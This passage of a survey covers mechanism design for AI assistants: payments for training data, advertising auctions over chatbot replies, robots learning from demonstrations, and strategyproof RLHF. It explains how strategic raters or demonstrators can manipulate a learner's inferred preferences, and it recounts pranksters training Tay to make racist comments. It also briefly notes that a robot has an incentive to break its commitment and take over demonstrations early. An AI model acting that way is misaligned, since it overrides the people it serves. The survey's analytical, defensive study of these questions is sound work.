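| 1.5 times | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| Twice | 3.54 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| Three times | 4.00 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without a charge, this group would have more than tripled the value it got by doubling its claimed size, and total welfare would have fallen by a third. With the charge, the lie left the group worse off. The theorem guaranteed the second finding, because it applies to any fixed set of candidates and the experimenters programmed the lies. The numbers are more useful as a sign of how much damage a crude lie can do when there is no charge.

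Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation. To find how much worse off a group makes the others, the provider has to know what model it would have trained without that group, which takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during the same run, which requires no extra training. But those versions depend on the group's own report, so reporting honestly is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. Doing the extra training runs but making them shorter keeps that guarantee, though the provider may end up owing groups money.

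### Charging advertisers for influence over a reply

The VCG proof requires the assistant to find the option with the highest reported total. If its search can miss that option, someone may gain by misreporting to steer the search. The proof still holds if the assistant fixes a shortlist before it sees any reports and then picks the option on it with the highest reported total. But a question has an enormous number of possible replies, and language models usually draw replies at random instead of always giving the same one.

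*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, an auction for advertisers who want to influence an assistant's replies. Software drafts several candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much each reply is worth to it. MOSAIC then picks one reply at random. The probability of picking a reply grows exponentially with its total reported value, and also depends on how likely the assistant would have been to write it without advertising. Advertisers pay according to a formula that the economist Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987, which makes honest reporting their best strategy on average, however few replies are drafted.

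Suppose there is one advertiser and two drafts that the ordinary assistant would be equally likely to write. One mentions the advertiser's brand and is worth €1 to them, and the other is worth nothing. With one natural setting of the auction, an honest report gives the first draft a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The advertiser pays 11 cents on average and has an average net gain of 62 cents. Claiming €2 raises the chance to 88 per cent and the average payment to 33 cents, which reduces the net gain to 55 cents.

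Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 invented questions, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random seeds, for a total of 1,250 cases. When the drafting software was given the advertisers' identities, four drafts brought the replies closer to the theoretical ideal than 20 drafts did without this information. With 20 drafts and this information, the replies almost reached the estimated ideal, and the process used about as much computation as five ordinary queries. No real advertisers took part, so the tests don't show whether advertisers would bid honestly.

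Taking part in MOSAIC can leave an advertiser worse off. In an ordinary auction, people who stay away get nothing and pay nothing. Here, an advertiser who stays away is still affected by the reply, which may praise a competitor. Soumalias and colleagues show that no rule can produce the ideal replies, keep everyone honest and also guarantee that nobody loses by joining. They do guarantee that advertisers who place no negative value on any draft will not lose on average.

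*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design that sells influence one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each advertiser has a language model that gives probabilities for the next token. The auction averages these probabilities, weighted by the advertisers' bids. Suppose one airline bids €3 and its model gives "Alpha" a 100 per cent chance of coming next, while a rival bids €1 and its model gives "Beta" a 100 per cent chance. "Alpha" then has a 75 per cent chance.

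The first airline's price is the lowest bid that would still have produced "Alpha" with the same random draw. Suppose the draw is a number between 0 and 1, and "Alpha" comes up whenever it is below 0.75. If the draw is 0.5, any bid above €1 would have produced "Alpha", so the airline pays €1. If "Beta" comes up, the airline pays nothing.

Dütting and colleagues tested this with a modified version of Google's Bard. When an invented airline and an invented resort shared an advertisement for Hawaii, the text mentioned both if the airline's share of the bids was between 40 and 75 per cent. With two competing hotels, the text usually named only one. When the hotels' bids were nearly equal, the model mixed them up and advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel" that didn't exist.

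The token auction assumes that the auctioneer knows each advertiser's model and that advertisers can misreport only their bids. Soumalias and colleagues object that advertisers could easily manipulate the auction by submitting a false model. They also point out that an advertiser might pay for every word of a sentence up to its brand name and then lose the auction for the name.

Later designs for advertising make different compromises:

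- *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains a single model to take the bids into account as it writes. Advertisers pay what they bid, and the design achieves its incentive properties only approximately.
- *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) holds a separate auction for each segment of a reply. It counts unpaid content as part of total welfare, so an advertisement gets in only if it adds more than it displaces.
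- *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) estimates how likely a reply is to make the user click. It proves that payments can make honest bidding best on average exactly when a higher bid never lowers the expected engagement. Apart from a constant, only one payment rule then works.

In all of these, the bidders are advertisers. The person who asked the question submits no report, and only the designer's choice of weights or penalties protects their interests.

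### Who would pay an assistant

Firms already pay for advertising and computing time, and a company can charge its departments for a shared model. Charging the public for its opinions would be much harder. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and users who answer don't even have an incentive to choose carefully (Cai and Li, 2025, *Users as Annotators*). If OpenAI charged them for the influence of their answers, many would presumably stop answering.

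Doing without payments also has a drawback. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof way of training a model on several people's feedback falls short of the best policy by an amount that doesn't shrink with more data.

People may also struggle to name a price. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes that people are often better at saying which of two outcomes they prefer than at giving a number. It cites earlier work by Kandasamy and colleagues in which people gave numerical feedback over many rounds, and honesty was their best strategy under VCG only in the long run.

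A household could use points instead of money. Points don't help with a single decision, because unspent points are worthless. If Ann, Ben and Cara each have 100 points and only the cottage to spend them on, all three will bid 100, which amounts to a majority vote. Points work better when they have to last for many decisions, because spending more on one leaves less for the others. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that a related system of quotas approaches the best possible outcome as the number of similar, unrelated decisions grows.

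Under such a system, two people who choose a film together every evening might each be allowed to say "I care a lot" on 15 evenings a month. Someone who says so on an evening when they hardly care has one fewer left for an evening when they care a lot. Everyone gets the same allowance, however rich they are.

The designer has to know roughly how often people really care a lot, though. With a quota of 15 films a month, someone who has strong feelings about only three has to invent twelve more, and someone who has strong feelings about 25 has to keep quiet about ten. With a budget of points, people have a reason to spend whatever they have left on the last evening, whether or not they care about the film.

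## Proofs and simulations of assistants that learn from demonstrations

An assistant can infer people's preferences by watching them do a job instead of asking what they want. Unlike a message, a demonstration has consequences of its own. For example, someone who wants a clean kitchen but cleans another room to mislead a household robot still has a dirty kitchen.

In two workshop papers from 2020, Fickinger and colleagues asked whether such consequences can keep people honest. The first introduced multi-principal assistance games. The second, subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* and written with Andrew Critch as an additional author, gave general conditions for honesty.

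### Demonstrations as votes

Each person has a private reward for every action in every situation. Each shows the robot a *trajectory*, a complete sequence of situations and actions, and the robot then follows a trajectory of its own. The robot aims to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards but observes only the demonstrations.

However it works internally, the robot turns several demonstrated trajectories into one trajectory or a lottery over several. Since there are finitely many possible trajectories, this is a voting rule in which trajectories are both the ballots and the candidates. If people care only about what the robot does later, Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance applies, so hardly any rule gives everyone a demonstration that is best whatever the others show. Fickinger and colleagues set aside two familiar ways around this result, single-peaked preferences and payments,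 because rewards for real tasks often have several peaks and they didn't want to involve money.

In the simplest case, each demonstration is a vote. Suppose three housemates each clean one room while the robot watches. The robot then cleans the room that most of them chose and breaks ties at random.

### How to mislead a robot that matches averages

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour a robot has observed. Fickinger and colleagues used a common version that describes each trajectory τ by a list of features φ(τ), such as the minutes spent in each room. It assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(τ), and that people are more likely to choose better trajectories:

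P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. The robot pools all the demonstrations and picks the weights w that make them most likely. At those weights, the average features the model predicts equal the average features of the demonstrations. The learned weights therefore depend on the demonstrations only through this average, which one person can shift.

Suppose Ann and Ben each steer a robot vacuum for 40 minutes. A minute of cleaning is worth 1 to Ann in the kitchen, 0.9 in the hall and nothing in the study. Ben cares only about the study and spends all his time there. Given the layout of the flat, Ann's best route takes 30 minutes in the kitchen and 10 in the hall, which is worth 39 to her. For the average of the two demonstrations to match this route, she would have to spend 60 minutes in the kitchen, 20 in the hall and −40 in the study to cancel out Ben's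 40. That is impossible, but she can look for the feasible route closest to it. If she exaggerates her preference for the kitchen by spending 36 minutes there, 3 in the hall and 1 in the study, she gets slightly closer than with her honest route, though the exaggerated route is worth only 38.7 to her.

With N people, a liar's target is N times the features she wants, minus the sum of the features the others showed. Fickinger and colleagues compute the lie that minimises the squared distance to this target, and they prove that a computer can find it in polynomial time. Four possible moves at each of 40 steps give about 10²⁴ sequences, too many to check one by one, so the solver works with how often the liar takes each action in each place at each step. The squared distance is a quadratic function of these frequencies, and the constraints are linear because she must leave each place as often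 as she arrives there, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem. The difficulty of computing a lie therefore gives little protection against it, although the liar does need to know what the others have shown.

However, moving the average closer to the target doesn't necessarily increase Ann's reward. If the robot simply divided its time in the average proportions, she would get half the value of her own demonstration plus half the value of Ben's, which comes to 19.5 if she is honest and 19.35 if she lies. Honesty would be her best choice whatever Ben did, as under random dictatorship. Her reward just adds up minute by minute, whereas people sharing an averaging thermostat each have an ideal temperature and can gain by exaggerating to pull the average towards it. Lying benefits Ann because the robot instead plans the best route for the weights it has inferred, and a small change in those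 weights can switch it to a very different route.

### A simulated liar

Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people demonstrating their preferences to a robot on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 steps. One person was always honest. The other had weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on the three features and used a solver to choose a demonstration. When the honest person cared only about the first feature, the strategic person did best by being honest too. When the honest person cared only about the third feature, which was worth nothing to the strategic person, the solver found a misleading demonstration. The robot inferred different weights from it and used them to plan its route.

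In the paper with Critch, Fickinger and colleagues also varied how much the strategic person cared about the demonstration itself. When they set this weight above 100, the person became honest and the two people's total reward rose significantly.

The simulation shows that the attack can work, but not how often real people would try it or succeed. The grid was small, only one of the two people was strategic, and the solver was given the other person's demonstration. The solver also minimised the distance to the target features instead of maximising the person's reward, which is why the earlier paper calls the lie an approximate best response. The threshold of 100 therefore compares a reward with a squared distance between features, so it is a poor guide to how much real people would have to care.

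### Making people live with their demonstrations

The remedy is to collect demonstrations where they matter to the people who give them. Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements *collegial*. Each person maximises

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's trajectory)

where β measures how much the demonstration matters to them compared with what the robot does afterwards. At β = 0, Gibbard's theorem applies in full.

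A demonstration directly affects the person who gives it, so it is not cheap talk. A dishonest demonstration leaves that person worse off, but the loss is not a payment, because nobody collects it and its size doesn't depend on the harm to others. An honest demonstration involves no loss, since it is what the person would have done anyway.

One of the three housemates might value a clean kitchen at 0.5, a clean hall at 0.4 and a clean study at 0.1. If the other two clean the hall and the study, and this person honestly cleans the kitchen, the three rooms tie, which is worth 1/3 to them on average. If they clean the hall instead, the robot will clean the hall too, which is worth 0.4. The lie gains them 0.067 but loses them 0.1β because they give up cleaning the kitchen, so at β = 1 they prefer to be honest. With values of 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12, a person would still lie at β = 1, because they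 would gain 0.097 and lose only 0.02.

If a person's values, from highest to lowest, are a, b and c, and these add up to 1, the person can gain by lying only when b − 1/3 is greater than β(a − b). If all such values are equally likely, the share of people who could ever gain by lying is 1/(3(1 + 2β)).

| How often the robot repeats its choice after one demonstration | β | Share who could gain by lying |
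|---|---|---|
| The demonstration itself doesn't matter | 0 | 33.3% |
| 30 times | 1/30 | 31.3% |
| 7 times | 1/7 | 25.9% |
| Once | 1 | 11.1% |
| Once, with the demonstration counting ten times as much | 10 | 1.6% |

The values for β = 0 and β = 1 match the 1/3 and 1/9 that Fickinger and colleagues report. The earlier paper gives 1/9 as the share of preferences for which demonstrating removes the incentive to lie, but the correct figure is the difference between the two values, 2/9. The share of preferences that still reward lying never reaches zero, because someone who is almost indifferent between two rooms loses almost nothing by lying.

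### Checking the guarantee

Fickinger and colleagues also state a much stronger result. They claim that if every reward is a whole number from 0 to M and β is greater than M, then under every possible rule each person has a demonstration that is best whatever the others do. They reason that a person who lies gives up at least one unit of reward and so loses at least β, which the robot can't make up for if it can bring at most M. When rewards needn't be whole numbers, the condition becomes β greater than M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's highest reward and their next highest.

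This reasoning works for a single step. But M limits the reward for one step, while the formula for what people maximise adds up the rewards of a whole trajectory. Suppose there are three possible routes of 40 steps, and each step is worth 0 or 1, so that M is 1. To one person, route A is worth 40, B is worth 39 and C is worth 0. The robot follows the route that most people demonstrate and breaks ties at random. If the other two people demonstrate B and C, the first person gets 26.3 on average by honestly demonstrating A and 39 by demonstrating B. Lying gains them 12.7 and loses them β, so they do better by lying at β = 2, even though the theorem implies that people will be honest for any β above 1.

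The argument holds for T steps only if β is greater than T × M, which is 40 in this example. If rewards aren't whole numbers, the required β also depends on the smallest gap between a person's best whole trajectory and any worse one. For someone with Ann's values of 1, 0.9 and 0, the stated bound is 10, but a guarantee over 40 steps could require a β of up to 400.

Ties cause another, milder problem. If routes A and B are both worth 40 to this person, they can switch between them to suit what the others show without losing anything. No value of β makes one demonstration always best for them, although they will always show the robot one of their favorite routes.

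### How much do people care about the demonstration itself?

Assistants are useful because they do most of the work, so β will usually be small. Fickinger and colleagues note that a demonstration carries less weight the more often the robot acts afterwards. If a housemate cleans once and the robot then repeats its choice for 30 evenings, the demonstration prevents almost none of the lies that a plain vote would allow.

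People can have more at stake when a demonstration is real work, such as driving a car or treating a patient. Fickinger and colleagues use the chatbot Tay as an example of low stakes. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations, and pranksters trained it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. The pranksters knew they were training it, wanted something different from what Microsoft and other users wanted, and could send many extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had read people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

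But in their model, a demonstration carries a penalty only if it departs from what the person really wants. The threat of embarrassment at work applies to anyone who sends a certain kind of message, including people who mean it, so it could also stop people from honestly expressing unpopular preferences. That may be desirable when the preference is for racist jokes, but it doesn't make the demonstrations more accurate.

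A music player experiment offers some evidence on how people behave when they have little to lose. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people to use a custom player and analysed the behaviour of 657. The songs were random for everyone. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end gave on average 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. Participants gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes if they were told that the algorithm gave more weight to these, and 6.4 if they were told that it gave more weight to listening time. Nearly half said they acted strategically on the platforms they used outside the study, and some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it.

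These people were mostly trying to teach an algorithm that served them, like the person who makes one paperclip and one staple to inform a robot about their preferences. They had no reason to mislead it at others' expense. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. People give up very little by skipping a song after five seconds, so we can't tell from this how they would behave if the demonstration mattered more.

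For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Their theory also shows that misreporting can help others. A system with too little information about a minority's tastes may recommend popular items to everyone. If some majority users pretend to like a niche item, the system can learn to recommend it to the minority without giving anyone else worse recommendations.

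Fedorova and colleagues simulated this with data from the book site Goodreads. They altered the records of 80 per cent of the users who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, so that these users appeared to support ten niche books and their authors. A small language model trained on the altered records could make significantly better recommendations to the niche readers, with very little effect on overall accuracy. The simulated users acted for the minority's benefit, but selfish users could use the same method to promote a book that nobody else wants.

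### Repeated demonstrations and what commitment adds

Fickinger and colleagues also studied a version based on the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of repeated choice. Each option gives each person a fixed reward. The robot can choose an option itself or let a person choose. When a person chooses, the robot sees which option they pick but not how much it is worth to them.

Suppose everyone takes the same number of turns and the robot then makes one final choice. A person loses at least the difference in value between their best and second-best options each time they choose dishonestly, and the final choice can't bring them more than their best option is worth. Someone who values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 therefore has nothing to gain from lying on more than five turns. If the robot counts the option each person chose most often as their vote, changing that vote takes lies on at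 least half the turns. With more than ten turns, that means more than five lies, so this person has no reason to change their vote. This works only because people act many times and the robot acts once.

Even honest demonstrations can fail to reveal the best compromise. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, but neither person ever chooses it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that watches people choose and then settles on one option can lose welfare in every round this way, even when everyone reliably picks their favourite. The robot loses no welfare when it learns from only one such person.

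To learn more than people's favourites, Fickinger and colleagues propose a procedure in which everyone picks an option in each round, and the robot carries it out only if that person hasn't picked it before. People who prefer rewards sooner will pick their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on. An option gets one point from each person who picks it in the first round, half a point in the second, a third in the third, and so on. At the end, the robot draws an option with probability proportional to its points. Half the time overall, though, it stops after one of the rounds and chooses completely at random. With m options, the best possible welfare is at most on the order of √(m log m) times the expected welfare. In the example with two people, the expected total is 0.66, compared with 0.6 for drawing one person's favourite and 0.8 for the compromise.

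Everyone hands out the same number of points, so drawing an option in proportion to its points is equivalent to picking a person at random and then drawing an option from their ranking, with higher-ranked options more likely. This lottery is one of the strategyproof rules that Gibbard's theorem allows. The robot has to be bound to it because, as with the median thermostat, once people report honestly, the robot has a reason to abandon the rule, in this case by picking the option that looks best.

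The robot may also have an incentive to cut the demonstrations short. While people are in control, each pursues their own favourite trajectory, so a robot that aims to maximise total welfare will do better by taking over as soon as it has learned enough. If people expect two turns each instead of a promised twenty, they give up less by lying. The commitment therefore has to cover how long people stay in control. The robot can do without commitment only if β really is high enough, because people will then demonstrate a favourite trajectory even if the robot is free to do what it estimates is best.

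### Later work

Much of the later work on assistance games keeps to one person:

- *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackles an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward settings, but its two players still share a reward.
- Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person can observe.
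- *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round, provided that the sequence is fixed before the game begins.

Research on inverse reinforcement learning has come closer to addressing strategic demonstrators. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a radar can hide its strategy from an adversary by deliberately choosing worse actions. Like a dishonest demonstrator, the radar gives up some reward now to mislead whoever is watching. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) infers the rewards of players who act strategically towards one another. It evaluates a learned reward by how well it performs in the game where someone will use it, and doesn't require the learner to recover the true reward. That standard would also suit a multi-principal robot, but the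 players are competing with each other rather than trying to influence what the learner infers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues study ratings, which are harder to keep honest by collegial means. Clicking on the worse of two answers takes no more effort than clicking on the better one, so the incentive to be honest has to come almost entirely from the rule for combining them.

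## Proofs and data on assistants trained from many people's ratings

Developers commonly adapt chatbots to people's preferences with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model to their choices. In the standard version, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, the gap between two replies' scores determines how often raters should prefer the higher-scoring one:

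share who prefer it = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If one reply scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer it is 73 per cent. With a gap of 3 points, the chance is 95 per cent. The developer then trains the assistant to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

This procedure combines ratings from people who often disagree into a single set of scores. That makes it an aggregation rule, though hardly anyone who uses it chose it as one.

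### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this rule is in effect the Borda count. They assume that all labels are pooled with no record of who gave them, every pair of replies is compared equally often, and data is unlimited. A reply's Borda count is then the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the replies it could be compared with.

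Fitting stops when the model's predicted number of wins for each reply matches the actual number. A reply's predicted wins rise with its score, so replies that win more often get higher scores. An assistant that always gives the highest-scoring reply therefore gives the Borda winner.

Counting wins ignores how much each comparison matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' ratings. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers on topics other than Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users gain 1 when the assistant leaves the grants out, and the other 20 per cent lose 10. Leaving them out wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, even though it produces an average net loss of 1.2 per user (a gain of 0.8 minus a loss of 2).

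The choice of replies to compare also affects the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that adding similar options can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and the developer adds a slightly worse version of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with the worse version, an average of 70 per cent, so B now comes first even though no rater's preference between A and B has changed.

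Raters can also exploit the rule. In the earlier Borda example, the third person preferred restaurant B to A and A to C, and made B win by ranking C above A. As a rater, this person would mark C as better than A whenever the two came up together. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of just one. This helps a developer see where preferences conflict, but the developer still has to decide how to combine them.

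### Keeping each rater's labels separate

A developer could instead record who gave each label, estimate each rater's preferences and then combine the estimates openly. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied such methods. They describe each reply by numerical features, such as its length or formality, and assume its value to a rater is a weighted sum of those features. Each rater has their own weights, but may label replies as if their weights were different.

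In the simplest example, two raters have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each cares about only one feature. The assistant can give reply a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or reply b, with features (3/4, 0).

| | Value of reply a | Value of reply b |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second rater, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| First rater, claimed weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
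| Total if the first rater lies | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method from 2024, chooses the reply with the highest total after allowing for estimation error. With plenty of data, it chooses reply a if both raters are honest, but reply b if the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature when labeling replies. The lie raises the first rater's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second rater's from 1/2 to 0.

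MaxMin-RLHF, which applies the "least misery" rule, has the same weakness. Suppose the second rater's weights are (1/2, 1/2). Reply a is then worth 1/2 to each rater, while b is worth only 3/8 to the second, so the method chooses a. If the first rater again claims (1, −1), a appears worthless to that rater and the method switches to b.

A single liar can do much more damage in a larger group. Suppose ten raters each value one reply at almost 0.1, and an eleventh gets nothing from it. Another reply is worth 0.01 to the eleventh rater and nothing to the others. It also rhymes, which none of the raters value. If the eleventh rater labels replies as if rhyme were worth 1 to them, the rhyming reply gets a slightly higher reported total, and true welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that one strategic rater can destroy almost all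 the welfare the assistant could have produced.

This construction depends on how strong a preference raters may claim, though. The method lets anyone claim a preference ten times as strong as those the honest raters hold, so the liar can outweigh all ten of them. A lower cap on claimed weights would limit the damage.

### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare with k raters. Their proof gives each reply its own feature, so that raters can rank the replies in any order, as in an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategyproof methods are then those that follow one fixed rater's preferences or choose between two fixed replies.

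These methods do very badly on some preferences. Suppose ten raters each value their favourite reply at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost nothing. If nine of them share a favourite, and it is the tenth rater's second choice, that reply is worth almost 10 in total. A method that always picks the tenth rater's favourite produces a total of about 1. Drawing a rater at random doesn't help if all ten have different favourites and the same second choice, and more data doesn't help either.

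To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues make the assumption mentioned earlier, that the assistant can combine any attainable level of one feature with any attainable level of the others. The average features it can produce then form a *hyperrectangle*, a box in any number of dimensions. The example with two replies breaks this assumption because no reply combines 3/4 of the first feature with 1/2 of the second.

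Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's labels alone, by finding the weights that make those labels most likely.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the rater used. The more labels there are, the smaller the region.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives all the medians that the labels leave open.
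4. Value each way the assistant could behave by the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the behaviour with the highest value on this test.

If the labels revealed everyone's weights exactly, the algorithm would apply Moulin's median to each feature separately. In the best behaviour, each feature is as high as the box allows if its median weight is positive, and as low as the box allows if it is negative. So raters in effect vote each feature up or down and, as with the thermostat, they can't gain by lying.

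With real labels, a small incentive to exaggerate remains. Someone who slightly prefers longer replies may claim a strong preference so that random errors don't make them appear to prefer shorter ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the gain from misreporting is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per rater, and κ is larger when the comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. Quadrupling n therefore halves this limit if coverage stays the same. Raters can't influence κ, because it depends on which replies they see, not how they label them.

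The paper also proves that the algorithm's welfare falls short of the best policy's by at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where the second term again depends on coverage. To make that term small, each rater must supply many more than k² labels, which is over 10,000 each for a group of 100.

The first term is wrong when preferences are lopsided. Its proof relies on the median and the average of a large group converging, but they may not. Suppose 60 per cent of raters give length a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it −4. However many raters join, the median stays at 1 and the average at −1. The assistant writes the longest replies it can, although the shortest would maximise total welfare. Adding raters therefore leads to the best policy only if, on every feature, the majority prefers the direction that increases total welfare.

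### Summarising an assistant by its impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz and colleagues study how to combine preferences once people have reported them, leaving aside the estimation problem. They also treat a reply's value as a weighted sum of its features. Their assistant answers a stream of questions, each with two possible replies. It chooses between them at random, with a higher probability for the reply that scores better. They measure welfare relative to an assistant that flips a coin each time.

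They summarise each model by its *impact vector*. For each question, they multiply the difference in features between the two replies by how far the probability of the first reply exceeds one half. The impact vector is the average of these products over all questions.

Suppose half the questions offer two replies that differ only in detail, by two units, and the other half offer two that differ only in humour, also by two units. An assistant that picks the more detailed reply 90 per cent of the time and the funnier one 40 per cent of the time has an impact of 0.4 on detail and −0.1 on humour. Compared with choosing by coin flip, someone with weights of 3 for detail and 1 for humour gains 3 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.1, while someone with weights of −1 and 2 loses 0.6.

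Two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone, even if they answer particular questions differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, in which every point is the impact of some model. A designer can therefore find the best model by looking for the best point in this shape, which is much easier than searching through the model's parameters.

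### Voting question by question

This approach leads to a family of strategyproof rules. On each question, a person's reported weights imply a vote for one of the two replies, and the rule turns everyone's votes into a probability of choosing each reply. An extra vote for a reply must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must make it certain. A person's welfare adds up over the questions, and a vote on one question doesn't affect the others, so an honest vote is best on each. Exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect, because the rule counts only which reply a person favors. These rules avoid Gibbard's limit because people's preferences must be weighted sums of known features, whereas his theorem allows any ranking.

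Under one such rule, the assistant gives each reply with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If 70 per cent of people prefer the detailed reply, the assistant gives it 70 per cent of the time. This is random dictatorship with a new draw for every question. Taken literally, it would require a separate model for each person and a draw to decide which one answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model, through its own randomness, can have the same impact as this lottery, and so give everyone the same expected welfare, provided that the impact lies inside the shape. If it lies on the surface, a single model can come as close as the designer likes.

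But random dictatorship can do very badly. Suppose nine people prefer the first of two replies by 1 and a tenth prefers the second by 10. The total favours the second by 1, so an assistant that always gives the second does 0.5 better than coin flips. Random dictatorship gives the second only one time in ten, so it does 0.4 worse than coin flips. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, whatever chance each person has of being drawn, there are preferences for which random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

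This is worse than the 1/k in Kleine Buening and colleagues' theorem because people can now end up below the baseline. If nobody values any reply below zero, picking one of k people with equal chances and using their favourite reply achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the best possible total, since each person gets their favourite one time in k.

### When pooled training rewards honesty

Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof in the limit where raters always mark the reply they prefer. The three papers study different kinds of training, so this result need not contradict the other two, though it seems to.

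| Result | How the method treats labels | Which reply the assistant gives | Noise in the labels | Can a rater gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Pools them | The one with the highest score | None needed | Yes |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, two existing methods | Keeps each rater's separate | The one with the highest total or the highest minimum | Yes, but with enough labels to reveal the weights | Yes |
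| Wojtowicz and colleagues, in the limit | Pools them | A random draw | None | No |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, with ordinary labels | Pools them | A random draw | Yes | Yes, by exaggerating |

Pooling limits how much influence one rater can have. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, fitting matches the average features of the assistant's replies to the average features of the replies that raters marked. The trained assistant therefore has the same impact as one that answers each question by picking a rater at random and copying their label. A rater who supplies a tenth of the labels on every question is picked a tenth of the time, however strongly they feel, so whoever recruits the raters and assigns their questions decides how much influence each rater has. By contrast, methods that estimate each rater's weights and then add them up give more influence to raters who appear to feel strongly.

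Whether the assistant samples its replies or always gives the top one matters just as much. Suppose the earlier person who prefers B to A and A to C values B at 1, A at 0.5 and C at 0. If the assistant always recommends the top restaurant, marking C above A makes B win instead of A and gains this person 0.5. The lie has no downside because C never wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues' assistant, by contrast, has to pick A over C, or C over A, as often as the raters did. With three raters, the lie has the same effect on welfare as making the assistant pick C in a third of those cases. If the three possible pairs come up equally often, the liar loses about 0.06 per question and gains nothing. Ann's reason to mislead the robot vacuum likewise depended on whether it planned the best route or divided its time proportionally.

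Raters can gain in a different way when their labels are noisy. Under the standard formula, someone who slightly prefers detailed replies might mark them as better only 60 per cent of the time. If this person is one of ten raters and starts marking them as better every time, detailed replies become 4 percentage points more common. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that with noisy labels every rater gains by exaggerating their preferences, and that a stronger exaggeration always gains more. They suggest that noise explains why their result differs from Kleine Buening and colleagues'. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because raters can manipulate a Borda count even when their labels contain none. The strategyproof result also requires an assistant that samples.

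Whether such exaggeration counts as lying is debatable. Kleine Buening and colleagues define an honest rater as one whose labels vary at random in the way the formula predicts. They add that letting raters change individual labels would make it hard to distinguish manipulation from correcting noise. Someone who thinks carefully and always marks the reply they prefer isn't lying in the everyday sense. But the inconsistency in people's labels shows how strongly they feel, and the developer loses that information if everyone labels this way.

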